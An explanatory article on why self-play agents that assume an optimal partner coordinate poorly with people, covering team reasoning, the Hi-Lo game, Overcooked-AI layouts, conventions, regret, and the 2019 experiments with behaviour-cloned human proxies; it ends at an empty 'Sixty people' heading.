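# Why agents that assume an optimal partner fail with people: self-play, human models and team reasoning

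## Background: team reasoning, self-play and the cooking game

An agent that learns a cooperative task only by playing with copies of itself does very well with those copies but much worse with people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) showed this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified cooking game called Overcooked-AI. They attributed the gap to agents treating their human partner as optimal or as similar to themselves.

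Game theorists studied this kind of problem long before anyone trained such agents. Two players want the same thing, neither controls the other, and the best joint plan works only if both follow it. People often manage this easily. According to one account, called team reasoning, each player looks for the plan that is best for the pair and then does her part. Self-play training also searches for the best plan for a pair.

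### Hi-Lo

In the game Hi-Lo, two players each choose Hi or Lo without talking to each other. Each earns 2 if both choose Hi, 1 if both choose Lo, and nothing if their choices differ.

| | Partner chooses Hi | Partner chooses Lo |
|---|---|---|
| You choose Hi | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| You choose Lo | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the game, and the game theorist Michael Bacharach later named it. Gold and Colman (2018) report in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that virtually everyone who plays it in experiments chooses Hi. Yet standard game theory cannot explain why they should.

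In standard theory, each player chooses a best response, the action that earns her the most on average given what she believes the other will do. Suppose you think your partner will choose Hi with probability $p$. Then Hi earns you $2p$ on average and Lo earns you $1-p$, so Hi is better exactly when $p$ is above 1/3. But the theory gives you no way to work out $p$. You and your partner each know that the other is rational, but from this you can each conclude only that the other will choose Hi if she thinks you are likely enough to choose it. If you both expected Hi, you would both choose it and your expectations would be correct, and the same is true of Lo.

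Hi-Lo therefore has three Nash equilibria, combinations of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the other's. Two are Hi-Hi and Lo-Lo. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, note a third, in which both players randomise, choosing Hi with probability 1/3, and each earns only 2/3 on average, less than at Lo-Lo. Best-response reasoning doesn't rule out any of the three.

Gold and Colman reject one argument for choosing Hi because it undermines itself. The argument is that, knowing nothing about your partner, you should set $p$ to one half, so that Hi earns 1 on average and Lo earns 1/2. If this were sound, your partner could follow it too, would foresee your choice of Hi, and would choose Hi with certainty. Then $p$ would be 1, contradicting the assumption that it is one half. The argument treats your partner's choice as random, when she is reasoning about the game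 as you are.

The coin may still be a good model of how people actually think. Cognitive hierarchy theory ranks players by how many steps of strategic thinking they take. Players at the lowest level choose at random, players at the next level best-respond to those, and so on up. This theory also predicts that people will choose Hi. So people choosing Hi does not by itself show that they team reason, and Gold and Colman say there is experimental support for both team reasoning and some of its rivals. Their case for team reasoning rests more on its explanation of how fully rational players could have a reason to choose Hi.

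Caring about the partner's payoff does not solve the problem either. Suppose each player values a weighted mix of her own payoff and her partner's, $\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$, where $\lambda$ ranges from 0 (complete altruism) to 1 (complete egoism). In Hi-Lo the two payoffs are equal in every cell, so the mix always equals the original payoff, and two perfect altruists face the same problem as two egoists.

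### Team reasoning

Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden separately developed the theory of team reasoning, and the philosopher Natalie Gold has done much to formalize it. If a player in Hi-Lo reasons as an individual and asks "What should I do?", the answer depends on what the other player will do. A player who team reasons asks "What should we do?" instead. The answer is plainly that both should choose Hi, so she chooses Hi.

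Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, write this out as an argument with explicit premises. They say that a player "identifies" with a group when she conceives of it as a single agent with a single objective. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone in it knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Seen from one member's side, and slightly reworded, the schema runs:

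1. I belong to the group S.
2. All members of S identify with S and reason as members of it, and this is common knowledge among them.
3. All members of S want the group's payoff U to be as high as possible, and this too is common knowledge.
4. One combination of actions, A, gives a higher U than any other, and this is also common knowledge.

Therefore I should do my part of A.

In Hi-Lo, S is the pair of players, U is their shared payoff, and A is Hi-Hi. Each player can work through the argument alone and choose Hi without first guessing the other's choice.

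Premise 2 is the hardest to satisfy. Gold and Sugden state it in terms of identification with the group, and presuppose that the members also accept the reasoning itself. Gold and Colman require common knowledge that both players have adopted team reasoning. Both versions depend on the partner. If she is still deciding what to do based on her guess about you, the schema does not imply that you should choose Hi. Gold and Sugden give separate variants of the schema for groups in which some members may not identify with the group.

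Team reasoning still requires you to know how your partner thinks, but this need not be circular in the way that predicting her choice was. Her choice depended on what she expected of you, which depended on what you expected of her, and so on without end. Whether she sees the game as a problem "for us" can be a plain fact about her, which you might learn from experience or from something she has said.

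Bacharach and Sugden disagree about where this fact comes from. Bacharach treats identification as a psychological process that depends on how the situation strikes the player, and he thinks a game like Hi-Lo tends to bring it about. Sugden thinks a player can choose to reason as a team member, but she does so only with some assurance that the others will too. They also disagree about what a team aims at. In his later work, Sugden counts a joint plan as a solution if it leaves everyone better off than they could guarantee to be alone. Gold and Colman point out that even Lo-Lo can meet that standard. The version with the four premises above singles out Hi.

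Premise 4 is also limited to cases with a unique best combination. If two combinations tie for best, the schema yields no conclusion, and Gold and Sugden leave open what a team reasoner should do. Such ties are common in the cooking game.

### Common-payoff games, policies and self-play

Hi-Lo is the smallest example of a common-payoff game, a game in which all players receive the same reward, so that none of them gains from another's mistake. Most tasks of practical interest also take time. The usual way to write down such a task for two players has these parts:

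- a set of states, each of which describes the whole situation at one moment;
- a set of actions for each player, who all act at once, so that every timestep produces a joint action;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action;
- a reward, which depends on the state and the joint action and which both players receive in full.

A policy is a complete rule for acting. It takes what the player can observe and returns an action, or a probability for each action. When one player follows policy $a$ and the other follows policy $b$, the expected team reward is

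$$J(a,b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at timestep $t$ and the average runs over whatever chance there is in the game and in the policies. (Many papers give later rewards a little less weight. Scores in Overcooked-AI are normally plain sums.) Hi-Lo is the case with a single timestep, and there $J(\text{Hi},\text{Hi})=2$, $J(\text{Lo},\text{Lo})=1$ and $J(\text{Hi},\text{Lo})=0$.

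A best response to a partner who follows $b$ is any policy $a$ that maximizes $J(a,b)$ with $b$ fixed. A team-optimal plan is a pair $(a,b)$ that maximizes $J(a,b)$ when both can vary. Each half of a team-optimal plan is a best response to the other, since otherwise changing that half would improve the plan. The converse is false, since Lo is a best response to Lo but Lo-Lo is not team-optimal.

Self-play is a way of searching for a good pair. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy so that the more rewarding actions become more likely. In self-play the learning program supplies both players. It starts with a more or less random policy, plays many rounds against itself, updates the policy in the light of the rewards, and then plays the next rounds with the updated policy in both seats. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020),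 in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write the target of the procedure as

$$\arg\max_{(a,b)} J(a,b),$$

the pair of policies with the highest expected reward together. No other partner enters the formula.

Training does not always reach that target, because self-play can settle on a pair of strategies that no small change improves, even though a better pair exists. In Hi-Lo, if both copies begin by choosing Hi less than a third of the time, Lo earns more against the current copy, so each update makes Lo more likely and the pair ends up at Lo-Lo. Designers of self-play systems have various remedies. Carroll and colleagues, for example, added small rewards for useful intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and gradually reduced these rewards to zero during training.

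When self-play succeeds, its result is close to what a team reasoner would work out, which is the best combination for the pair, with one part for each player. The counterpart of premise 2 holds by construction, because the training partner is a copy running the same policy.

### Overcooked-AI

Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked-AI because existing test environments had not been designed to make coordination hard. It is a stripped-down version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*, in which players run a kitchen together against the clock. Two cooks stand on a small grid of floor tiles with counters, cooking pots, a serving area, and dispensers that never run out of onions or dishes. To make a soup the players

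1. put three onions into a pot, one at a time;
2. wait 20 timesteps while the soup cooks;
3. fetch a dish and take the soup out of the pot with it;
4. carry the soup to the serving area.

Each delivery earns both players a reward of 20, whoever did the work. At every timestep each player takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves something depending on the tile in front of the player. A round in the original experiments lasted 400 timesteps, so a score of 200 means ten soups. (The current software, *Overcooked-AI*, is a little more flexible and allows up to three ingredients in a soup.)

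The cooks have to coordinate their movements, because they cannot stand on the same tile. They also have to divide the tasks, because a cook who fetches a dish when her partner is already bringing one wastes the trip. The game is fully observable, so neither player has private information. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) point out in *OvercookedV2* that in such a game each player could in principle compute every team-optimal plan from the current state alone and start on her part of one. Two players who did that would fail to coordinate only if they picked plans that clash immediately.

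The five standard kitchen maps, or layouts, make different demands on players. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) describes them most plainly, for a version of the game that uses tomatoes instead of onions.

- Cramped Room is one small shared space. Either player can do every step of the work, and the difficulty is to keep out of each other's way.
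- Asymmetric Advantages puts each player in a room of her own. In one room the onions are far from the pots and the serving area is near, and in the other it is the reverse. Both could make soup alone, but they do better if the player beside the onions fills the pots and the player beside the serving area delivers.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop around a central counter. The players can both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, and the two work equally well. If they go opposite ways, they block each other.
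- Forced Coordination splits the kitchen so that neither player can finish a soup. One has the onions and the dishes and can only pass them over a counter, and the other has the pots and the serving area. Collisions are impossible here, and everything depends on a shared plan.
- Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a counter. Each player can make soup alone by walking all the way round, but the pair is faster if one hands onions across the counter to the other. Few players see this at once, and the choice between clockwise and anticlockwise comes up here as well.

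The Counter Circuit kitchen has roughly the same structure as Hi-Lo. Passing onions across the counter is better than carrying them around it if both players do their part, but an onion left on the counter is useless until the other player picks it up. A team reasoner has a clear answer there, provided that her partner has also noticed the better plan. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, premise 4 fails because the two directions are tied, so asking "what should we do?" does not settle which way to walk.

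### Conventions and new partners

A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both partners use it. Walking clockwise in Coordination Ring is a convention, like driving on the left. Hu and colleagues isolate this difficulty in a game with ten identical levers, where two players earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. A pair trained together soon settles on one lever, say the fourth, and then earns 1 point every time. Another pair, trained in a separate run, may settle on the ninth and score equally well.

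Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, shows this. Let $(a_1,b_1)$ be the pair from one run and $(a_2,b_2)$ the pair from another. In the lever game, $J(a_1,b_1)$ and $J(a_2,b_2)$ are both 1. The cross-play score $J(a_1,b_2)$ is 1 if the two runs chose the same lever and 0 otherwise, so over many runs with arbitrary choices it averages 0.1. When the score is 0, each agent is still doing its half of a team-optimal plan, but the halves belong to different plans.

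Zero-shot coordination means working well, from the first encounter, with a partner never met in training. Hu and colleagues, who formalized the problem, considered the somewhat special case of designers who build their agents separately, such as car makers whose vehicles must share the road. They asked which training method all the designers should adopt so that their agents work well together. A person is a harder partner, since nobody has trained her to be easy to coordinate with. Gessler and colleagues defend cross-play as an easier substitute for tests with people. They argue that an agent that cannot coordinate with others produced by its own training method is unlikely to coordinate with a human. A low cross-play score is therefore a bad sign, but a high score is weaker evidence of success with people, because agents from the same method may share habits that people lack.

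To approximate human play without recruiting people for every test, researchers build a human model, a program that predicts or imitates what a person would do. The most common technique in this field is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning on recorded human play to train a policy that gives high probability to the action the person took in each situation. The resulting model can serve as a training partner or as a human proxy, which designers keep out of the agent's training and use in place of people to test the finished agent. Carroll and colleagues divided their recordings of human pairs into two halves and cloned one model from each, so that they could train an agent with the first model and test it with the second, which it had not met before.

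## How self-play builds in the assumption of an optimal partner

Self-play with one policy in both seats searches for the policy $a$ that maximizes $J(a,a)$, so changing $a$ changes both players at once. An agent meant for a particular person should instead maximize $J(a,h)$, where $h$ is that person's policy. Here $h$ stays fixed, and the agent has to adapt to it.

The best policy for self-play and the best policy for a particular partner can differ even in Hi-Lo. Optimal self-play settles on Hi, since $J(\text{Hi},\text{Hi})=2$. But if the partner picks Lo four times out of five, Hi earns 0.4 on average and Lo earns 0.8, so the best policy for this partner is Lo. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) traces the failures of jointly trained agents to this mismatch between what training optimizes and what the test measures.

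### An assumption without a belief

The way self-play training selects an agent's actions builds in the assumption that its partner will play well. The agent itself need not have any belief about its partner.

Suppose the agent is in state $s$ and its partner follows policy $b$. The value of taking action $x$ is then

$$Q_b(s,x)=\sum_y b(y\mid s)\,\bigl[r(s,x,y)+V_b(s')\bigr],$$

where $y$ runs over the partner's possible actions, $r$ is the immediate reward, and $V_b(s')$ is the average reward still to come from the next state $s'$, again with $b$ as the partner. Some learning methods calculate this value outright and others only estimate it from the rounds played, but all of them make high-value actions more likely.

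In self-play, $b$ is the agent's own copy. Late in training, the copy is skilled. If it reliably drops the last onion into the pot, walking off to fetch a dish has a high value, so the agent learns to do that. When a person replaces the copy, the weights $b(y\mid s)$ are wrong, but the agent doesn't recompute anything and keeps choosing the actions that were best with its copy.

The agent does meet a clumsy partner early on, when its copy is still clumsy. Later training gives it no reason to keep whatever it learned from that, because, as Strouse and colleagues put it, such agents "only ever need to coordinate with themselves". (Training also leaves the agent inexperienced in situations that its copy never brings about, which is a separate possible cause of failure.)

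You can still use the agent to predict its partner's actions by checking what it would do in the partner's position. Carroll and colleagues tried this and found that self-play agents predict people's actions poorly.

### Coupled planning

Carroll and colleagues also built a cook that makes the same assumption openly. Their method, coupled planning with replanning, involves no learning. The program works out in advance the best pair of routes for every combination of starting points and destinations. During the game it then repeats three steps:

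1. It searches over joint actions such as "get an onion" and "serve the dish" for the best joint plan from the current state, looking three deliveries ahead.
2. It carries out the first action of its own half of the plan.
3. It observes what the partner did, discards the rest of the plan and searches again.

The plans are only near-optimal, because the program ignores which way the cooks are facing and doesn't consider putting things down on counters.

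Replanning lets an agent adjust after its partner makes a surprising move, because the new plan starts from where she is now. But it doesn't help the agent predict her next move. In every new plan, the agent gives its partner the job that would be best for the team and assumes she will do it, no matter how often she has done something else.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a kitchen in which the person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that isn't full yet. The person is better placed to fill pots and the agent to deliver, so the best joint plan is for her to add an onion and for the agent to dish up the soup. But anyone watching would guess that she is about to pick up a dish. An agent that treats her as optimal relies on her turning round for the onion, and it keeps heading for its own dish dispenser. As a result, both cooks fetch a dish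 for the same soup and neither fills the pot.

In coupled planning, the designer can see the assumption and could replace it with a different prediction of the partner. A designer using self-play has to change the training instead, because the assumption isn't written in the code.

### What the assumption contains

Relying on a partner to carry out her part of the team-optimal plan means relying on three things:

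- she is competent, so she can find and carry out her part of a best plan;
- she uses the same convention, so where several plans tie she has picked the same one;
- she expects the agent to do its part, which is what makes it worthwhile to do hers.

A copy of the agent satisfies all of these automatically. A person can fail any one of them while satisfying the others.

The most obvious assumption is that the partner is competent. Carroll and colleagues noticed that their planner assumed optimal motion, while people played much more slowly. An agent that times its trip to the pot to match its partner's onion will stand waiting if the onion arrives late. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, a person who hasn't noticed that onions can be passed across the counter will leave the agent's onions lying on it.

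Two excellent cooks can still have different conventions. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents rely on one direction of travel for any given part of the task. People had no such preference, so the two collided, and went on colliding until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages the agents had learned to use only the top pot. People used both pots, so the agent would wait for a soup at the top one while the person was busy filling the bottom one. (Carroll and colleagues offer these as impressions from watching the games, and call them speculative.)

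Why does self-play fix on one convention and not learn several? Hu and colleagues explain this with symmetries, relabelings $\phi$ of a game that leave it unchanged, such as swapping the fourth and ninth levers in the lever game. If both players apply the relabeling, their score stays the same:

$$J(\phi(a),\phi(b))=J(a,b).$$

The self-play objective scores the two versions equally, so chance early in training determines which one the agents learn. But if only one player applies $\phi$, the score $J(a,\phi(b))$ can be as low as zero.

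Once both copies favour one lever, pulling another loses points, so further training reinforces the choice. This fits the philosopher David Lewis's idea of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity, and *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) says that self-play policies acquire such regularities. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) gives the extreme case of a cooperative game with free-form messages, where agents that learned from scratch would almost certainly not end up using English.

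*ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention more formally as a set of policies that all score well with one another. The sets can overlap, because an adaptive policy may follow different conventions with different partners. Self-play only requires the agent to belong to one of these sets.

Conventions also settle who does what. Bolander, Engesser and colleagues (2018), in *Better Eager Than Lazy?*, describe two agents who share a goal that either could reach alone with a single action. Each agent's plan assigns that action to the other, so neither acts, even though either plan would succeed if both agents followed it. Two coupled planners that broke ties differently could get stuck in the same way when a pot needs one more onion and both are holding one, because each would wait for the other to add it. Replanning wouldn't help, since nothing in the kitchen would have changed.

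Self-play also builds in the assumption that the partner can predict what the agent will do. In the Cramped Room kitchen, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents picked up a soup and kept trying to deliver it by going right and then down, even when a person in the top right corner blocked the way and another route was only one move longer. A copy of the agent would have kept clear of that corner, but even a person who cooks well may stand there, because she has no reason to foresee which way the agent will come.

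Distrust has a similar effect. A person in Counter Circuit may know that passing onions across the counter is fastest, but carry hers all the way round because she has seen other programs ignore onions left there. She is making a best response to what she believes about the agent, though to an observer she looks as if she never noticed the better plan. Premise 2 of the team-reasoning argument fails here, because it requires common knowledge that all the members reason as a team.

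### Why an opponent's mistakes help and a partner's mistakes hurt

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, even though the people they beat don't play like copies of the programs. So the difference between people and the training partner can't fully explain why agents trained by self-play fail with human partners.

Carroll and colleagues compare two small game trees. In each, the program first goes left or right, and then the person goes left or right.

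One game tree shows a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. The program goes right because a person who plays well can then hold it to 3, whereas she would hold it to less than 3 if it went left. If she picks the wrong branch by mistake after it goes right, the program gets 7 instead of 3.

The other tree is a common-payoff game. The program goes left, because both players get 8 if the person then goes right. If she goes left by mistake, both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

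The same contrast holds for larger games. Suppose training ends in a Nash equilibrium $(a^*,b^*)$, and write $u$ for the agent's reward. In a zero-sum game the opponent's best response is whatever makes $u$ lowest, so for any other opponent $h$

$$u(a^*,h)\ \ge\ u(a^*,b^*).$$

In a common-payoff game the partner's best response is whatever makes the shared reward highest, so for any other partner $h$

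$$J(a^*,h)\ \le\ J(a^*,b^*).$$

A Go program therefore scores at least as well against people as it does against its copy, if training has reached an equilibrium. But a cooking agent's policy can't score higher with any other partner than it does with its copy.

In a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't matter which equilibrium, and so which convention, self-play finds. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) note in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that every equilibrium of such a game consists of strategies that secure each player's best guaranteed result.

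How far below the ceiling can a cooperative agent fall? MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, define a strategy's vulnerability as its score in training minus its worst score against some set $S'$ of new players:

$$\text{Vul}=u(a^*,b^*)-\min_{h\in S'}u(a^*,h).$$

Vulnerability is never above zero for an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game. MacQueen and Wright contrast this with a game that amounts to the lever game with two levers, where vulnerability is 1, the entire score, even if $S'$ contains only players who also trained by self-play.

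Teams that mixed people with self-play-style agents did well in the video games Dota 2 and Capture the Flag, which appears to be counterevidence. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the agents' individual ability may explain these results, since a strong enough player can make up for its team's poor coordination. Consistent with that explanation, Strouse and colleagues report that agents trained in populations have cooperated with people in competitive team games, but that the same approach fails to produce robust partners for people in pure common-payoff games.

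### Splitting the shortfall

When an agent does worse with a person than with its copy, part of the drop may be unavoidable. Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. An agent can choose a bold plan, which pays 8 if the partner does her part and 1 if she doesn't, or a cautious plan, which pays 3 whatever she does. If she does her part with probability $p$, the bold plan earns on average

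$$8p+1(1-p)=1+7p.$$

This is more than 3 exactly when $p$ is above 2/7, or about 0.29. A self-play agent trains with a copy that always does its part, so it learns the bold plan and scores 8 in training.

Suppose it then meets a person for whom $p=0.2$. The bold plan earns 2.4, a shortfall of 5.6. An agent that knew exactly how she plays would choose the cautious plan and still earn only 3. So 5 points of the shortfall come from how she plays, and 0.6 from the agent's wrong expectation.

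| $p$ | Bold plan earns | Best available | Shortfall from 8 | Due to the partner | Due to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 3 | 5.6 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

At $p=0.5$ the agent's expectation is still badly wrong, since the partner fails to do its part half the time. But the agent loses no points by this mistake, because the bold plan is still the right choice. A wrong assumption about the partner lowers the score only when it leads the agent to choose a worse plan.

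For the general case, let $a^*$ be the self-play policy and $BR(h)$ the best response to the partner $h$. Then

$$J(a^*,a^*)-J(a^*,h)=\underbrace{J(a^*,a^*)-J(BR(h),h)}_{\text{due to the partner}}+\underbrace{J(BR(h),h)-J(a^*,h)}_{\text{due to the agent}}.$$

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) calls the amount due to the agent its cooperative regret. This regret is never negative because, by definition, no policy does better with $h$ than $BR(h)$ does. The paper also notes that $J(BR(h),h)$ doesn't depend on the agent. So redesigning the agent for a fixed partner can remove the regret, but it can't change the amount due to the partner.

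(The amount due to the partner can be negative if self-play got stuck on a poor plan. An agent that learned Lo scores 1 with its copy, but the best response to someone who always plays Hi scores 2.)

The split also distinguishes the ways the assumption fails. If a person walks the other way round a kitchen where both directions are equally good, an agent that walked her way would lose nothing, so the whole shortfall is regret. If she is slow, much of the shortfall is due to her, and no agent can recover that part. In Forced Coordination, if the person with the onions never passes any over the counter, every agent scores zero, so regret is also zero. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) gives this as a reason to judge agents by regret. An agent trained to raise its worst score could learn nothing from a partner with whom every policy scores the same, whereas a measure based on regret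 gives that partner no weight.

The loss is harder to attribute when the person carries her onions round because she distrusts the agent. If she never changes her mind, the loss is due to her. If she would start passing them after seeing the agent pick one up, then $h$ isn't fixed, and the agent's behavior can reduce that loss too.

An agent also cannot always bring its regret to zero with every one of several partners. Wang and colleagues give the example of two players who must each fetch one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they fetch different ones. If one possible partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second, any single policy has some regret with at least one of them. In a longer game such as Overcooked-AI, an agent can watch its partner and then adjust, so Wang and colleagues let their agent's policy depend on the history of play.

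Measuring regret requires finding $BR(h)$, but nobody can train an agent with a real person for millions of timesteps. Carroll and colleagues instead trained an agent directly with the human proxy that they would later use as the test partner, and called its score the "gold standard". Training may not find the true best response, so this score can be too low. The measured regret is then too small, and the share of the shortfall attributed to the partner is too large.

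## The 2019 Overcooked experiments

Carroll and colleagues tested the predictions that agents that learn to play well with other programs would do much worse with people, and that using human data in training would recover much of the loss. They acknowledge that the general idea was not new, since researchers who build robots to work alongside people had already stopped modelling the person as optimal. One reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave this lack of novelty as their main doubt about the paper. Carroll and colleagues claimed only that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet examined the assumption of an optimal partner in deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network and the assumption comes in through training.

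They tested the predictions first with a human proxy and then with 60 real people.

### Two clones for each kitchen

Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and recorded their games. Each game lasted about 1,200 timesteps, three times as long as a test round. They kept 12 games for the Forced Coordination kitchen and 15 to 17 for each of the other four kitchens.

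The researchers threw out games that ended early and games with very low scores. The cutoff ranged from 150 points in Coordination Ring to 280 in Asymmetric Advantages, and they meant it to be roughly what one person could score alone. In Forced Coordination one person alone scores nothing, so the cutoff of 160 there must have had some other basis. The human models were therefore trained only on games between pairs who cooperated at least tolerably.

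For each kitchen, the researchers randomly split the human games in half, then cloned the training partner from one half and the human proxy from the other. Each clone therefore learned from only six to nine games, although each game supplied two recordings, one of each cook. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) mentions that these small datasets make it difficult to compare results across papers that use such proxies.

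With so little data, a clone will often face situations that no recording covers. Carroll and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by giving the clones a hand-made summary of the kitchen in 64 numbers, such as the relative positions of the other cook, the nearest onion and the nearest pot with a finished soup. A clone responds the same way to two situations that look alike in this summary. (The reinforcement learning agents received the full state.) The clones still got stuck sometimes, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues made a clone take a random action after three timesteps in the same position.

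The researchers trained five clones on each half of the games, then picked one from each half by hand, one as the training clone and the other as the human proxy. They looked for a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training clone, because a clone usually plays a little worse than the person it copies and they wanted a similar gap between the training clone and the proxy.

In the first three kitchens, most clones paired with copies of themselves scored about as well as an average person. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, they scored much lower. Results with the proxy are therefore weaker evidence about people in those two kitchens, where a shared plan matters most.

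### The agents

| Agent | How it learned or planned | Test partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | Reinforcement learning with its own copy | Proxy, people |
| Population agent | Reinforcement learning in a group of three agents | Proxy, people |
| Coupled planner | Search for the best joint plan, without learning | Proxy |
| Imitator | Behaviour cloning (this is the training clone itself) | Proxy |
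| Human-model agent | Reinforcement learning with the training clone | Proxy, people |
| Human-model planner | Search for the best plan given the training clone's moves | Proxy |
| Gold-standard agents | Reinforcement learning or search with the proxy itself | Proxy |

The population agent came from population-based training, a method that trains several agents side by side and replaces the weak ones. This population had three agents. In each round, every agent trained with the others, and then an altered copy of the best one replaced the worst. The copy differed in the settings of its learning program, such as how far a single update may change the policy. Each setting had a one-in-three chance of going up or down by a quarter. Carroll and colleagues thought these agents might work better with people than the self-play agents would, because each had to work with more than one partner.

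For the human-model agent, they built the training clone into the game. At every timestep, the program gives the clone the current state as input, draws an action from the clone's probabilities, and combines it with the agent's action to produce the next state. The clone never learns, so the agent's training is effectively a single-player problem. The goal is to find the policy $a$ that maximizes $J(a,\hat h)$, where $\hat h$ is the clone. They hoped this policy would also score well with the proxy or with a person.

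Training with the clone from the start went badly in most kitchens. A beginner whose partner can already cook collects rewards even when it does nothing useful, so the agents tended to learn to let the clone do all the work. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play on four of the five layouts and gradually replaced the agent's copy with the clone. In Cramped Room, the agent trained only with its copy for the first 500,000 timesteps, then played a growing share of games with the clone until 3 million timesteps, after which it trained only with the clone. They skipped the self-play stage in Forced Coordination, where the clone can't earn anything by itself. The gold-standard learner followed the same schedule with the proxy as its partner.

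So on four layouts the human-model agent started in self-play and then trained with a model cloned from human play. The experiment compares agents that finished training with a copy of themselves and agents that finished with a human-like partner. The second group had also trained with a wider range of partners, which matters when interpreting the results.

### Scores with the human proxy

Each agent played rounds of 400 timesteps with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues trained five separate versions of every learning agent and averaged each version's team reward over 100 rounds. They also repeated the tests with the starting positions swapped, which mattered most in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, where the two cooks have different jobs.

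The self-play and population agents scored very well with partners of their own kind. They did much worse with the proxy, struggling to match even the imitator. The human-model agent clearly beat the self-play and population agents, generally outscored the imitator, and came closer to the gold standard.

The gold-standard agent makes it possible to split the self-play agent's shortfall, and the human-model agent divides it further. Let $s$ be the self-play agent, $m$ the human-model agent, $g$ the gold-standard agent and $h$ the proxy. Then

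$$J(s,s)-J(s,h)=\underbrace{J(s,s)-J(g,h)}_{\text{due to the partner}}+\underbrace{J(g,h)-J(m,h)}_{\text{cost of an imperfect model}}+\underbrace{J(m,h)-J(s,h)}_{\text{gain from having the model}}.$$

The first term was generally positive. Even an agent trained with the proxy scored lower with it than two self-play agents scored together. Carroll and colleagues attributed this to the proxy's own mistakes, which no partner can fully make up for.

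The other two terms add up to the self-play agent's regret. Carroll and colleagues call the gap between the imitator and the gold standard large, and the self-play agent could barely reach the imitator's score, so its regret must have been large too. A different agent did much better with the same partner, so a poor partner can't explain the whole drop. The human-model agent removed much of the regret with a crude model, and Carroll and colleagues attribute the rest to differences between the training clone and the proxy.

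The imitator is a useful baseline, though one reviewer thought it inappropriate because the aim is to work with a person, not to act like one. The imitator is a mediocre cook that does no planning and never practised with anyone, while the self-play agent is an expert when it has the right partner. If the self-play agent does no better with the proxy than the imitator does, its skill isn't helping it work with that partner.

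There was an exception in Asymmetric Advantages. When the cooks were placed in one of the two possible arrangements, one agent paired with the proxy outscored two self-play agents, so the part of the shortfall due to the partner was negative. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the proxy's role in that arrangement is hard to learn by reinforcement learning, so the self-play score was not the best a pair could do.

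These results may not carry over fully to people, because the proxy resembles the training clone. The two were trained on different games, but they use the same 64-number summary, kind of network and rule for getting unstuck, and their data come from the same pool of players. An agent that has learned to work with one therefore has an advantage when paired with the other. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the clone is very likely closer to the proxy than to a real person, and they take the simulations to show the benefit of having a good human model.

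### The planners

The planning programs were too slow to run on more than two layouts. *Coupled and Model-based cooperative planning in Overcooked AI*, a student project by van Veen that repeated these experiments, lists the two layouts as Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages.

Two coupled planners working together scored higher than two self-play agents, as expected, since they search directly for the best joint plan. When one of them worked with the proxy, the score fell far below the gold standard. Carroll and colleagues thought that much of the drop came from the planner's assumption of optimal motion, which they could correct without any training. When they gave the planner the proxy's actual policy, it chose moves to suit those the proxy was going to make, and the score rose again.

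The planner that used the training clone as its model failed badly. The clone resembled the proxy, but wherever they differed, the planner mispredicted its partner's next move. The two cooks often got stuck in a loop until the end of the round and scored little or nothing.

This failure is partly due to a shortcut in the experiment. Searching through every action a partner might take, with its probability, would have required too much computation, so Carroll and colleagues made the human models always take their single most likely action, and all the cooks in these tests acted without randomness. Suppose the planner's model predicts that the partner will step aside, but the proxy stays where it is. The planner sees the same kitchen, makes the same prediction, and waits again. Some randomness in either cook's moves would eventually have broken the deadlock.

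Even so, the result counts against reading the paper as showing that any model of the person is better than assuming she is optimal. A planner that relies completely on a slightly wrong model can perform as badly as one that assumes a perfect partner. The human-model agent trained with the same kind of clone and did well, but that clone varied its actions, so the agent could not have learned to rely on one exact sequence of moves.

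(The planners' scores are also rougher than the others. To save computing time, Carroll and colleagues ran these games for 100 timesteps and multiplied the result by four. Every game begins with empty pots, so this counts the slow start four times.)

### Sixty people

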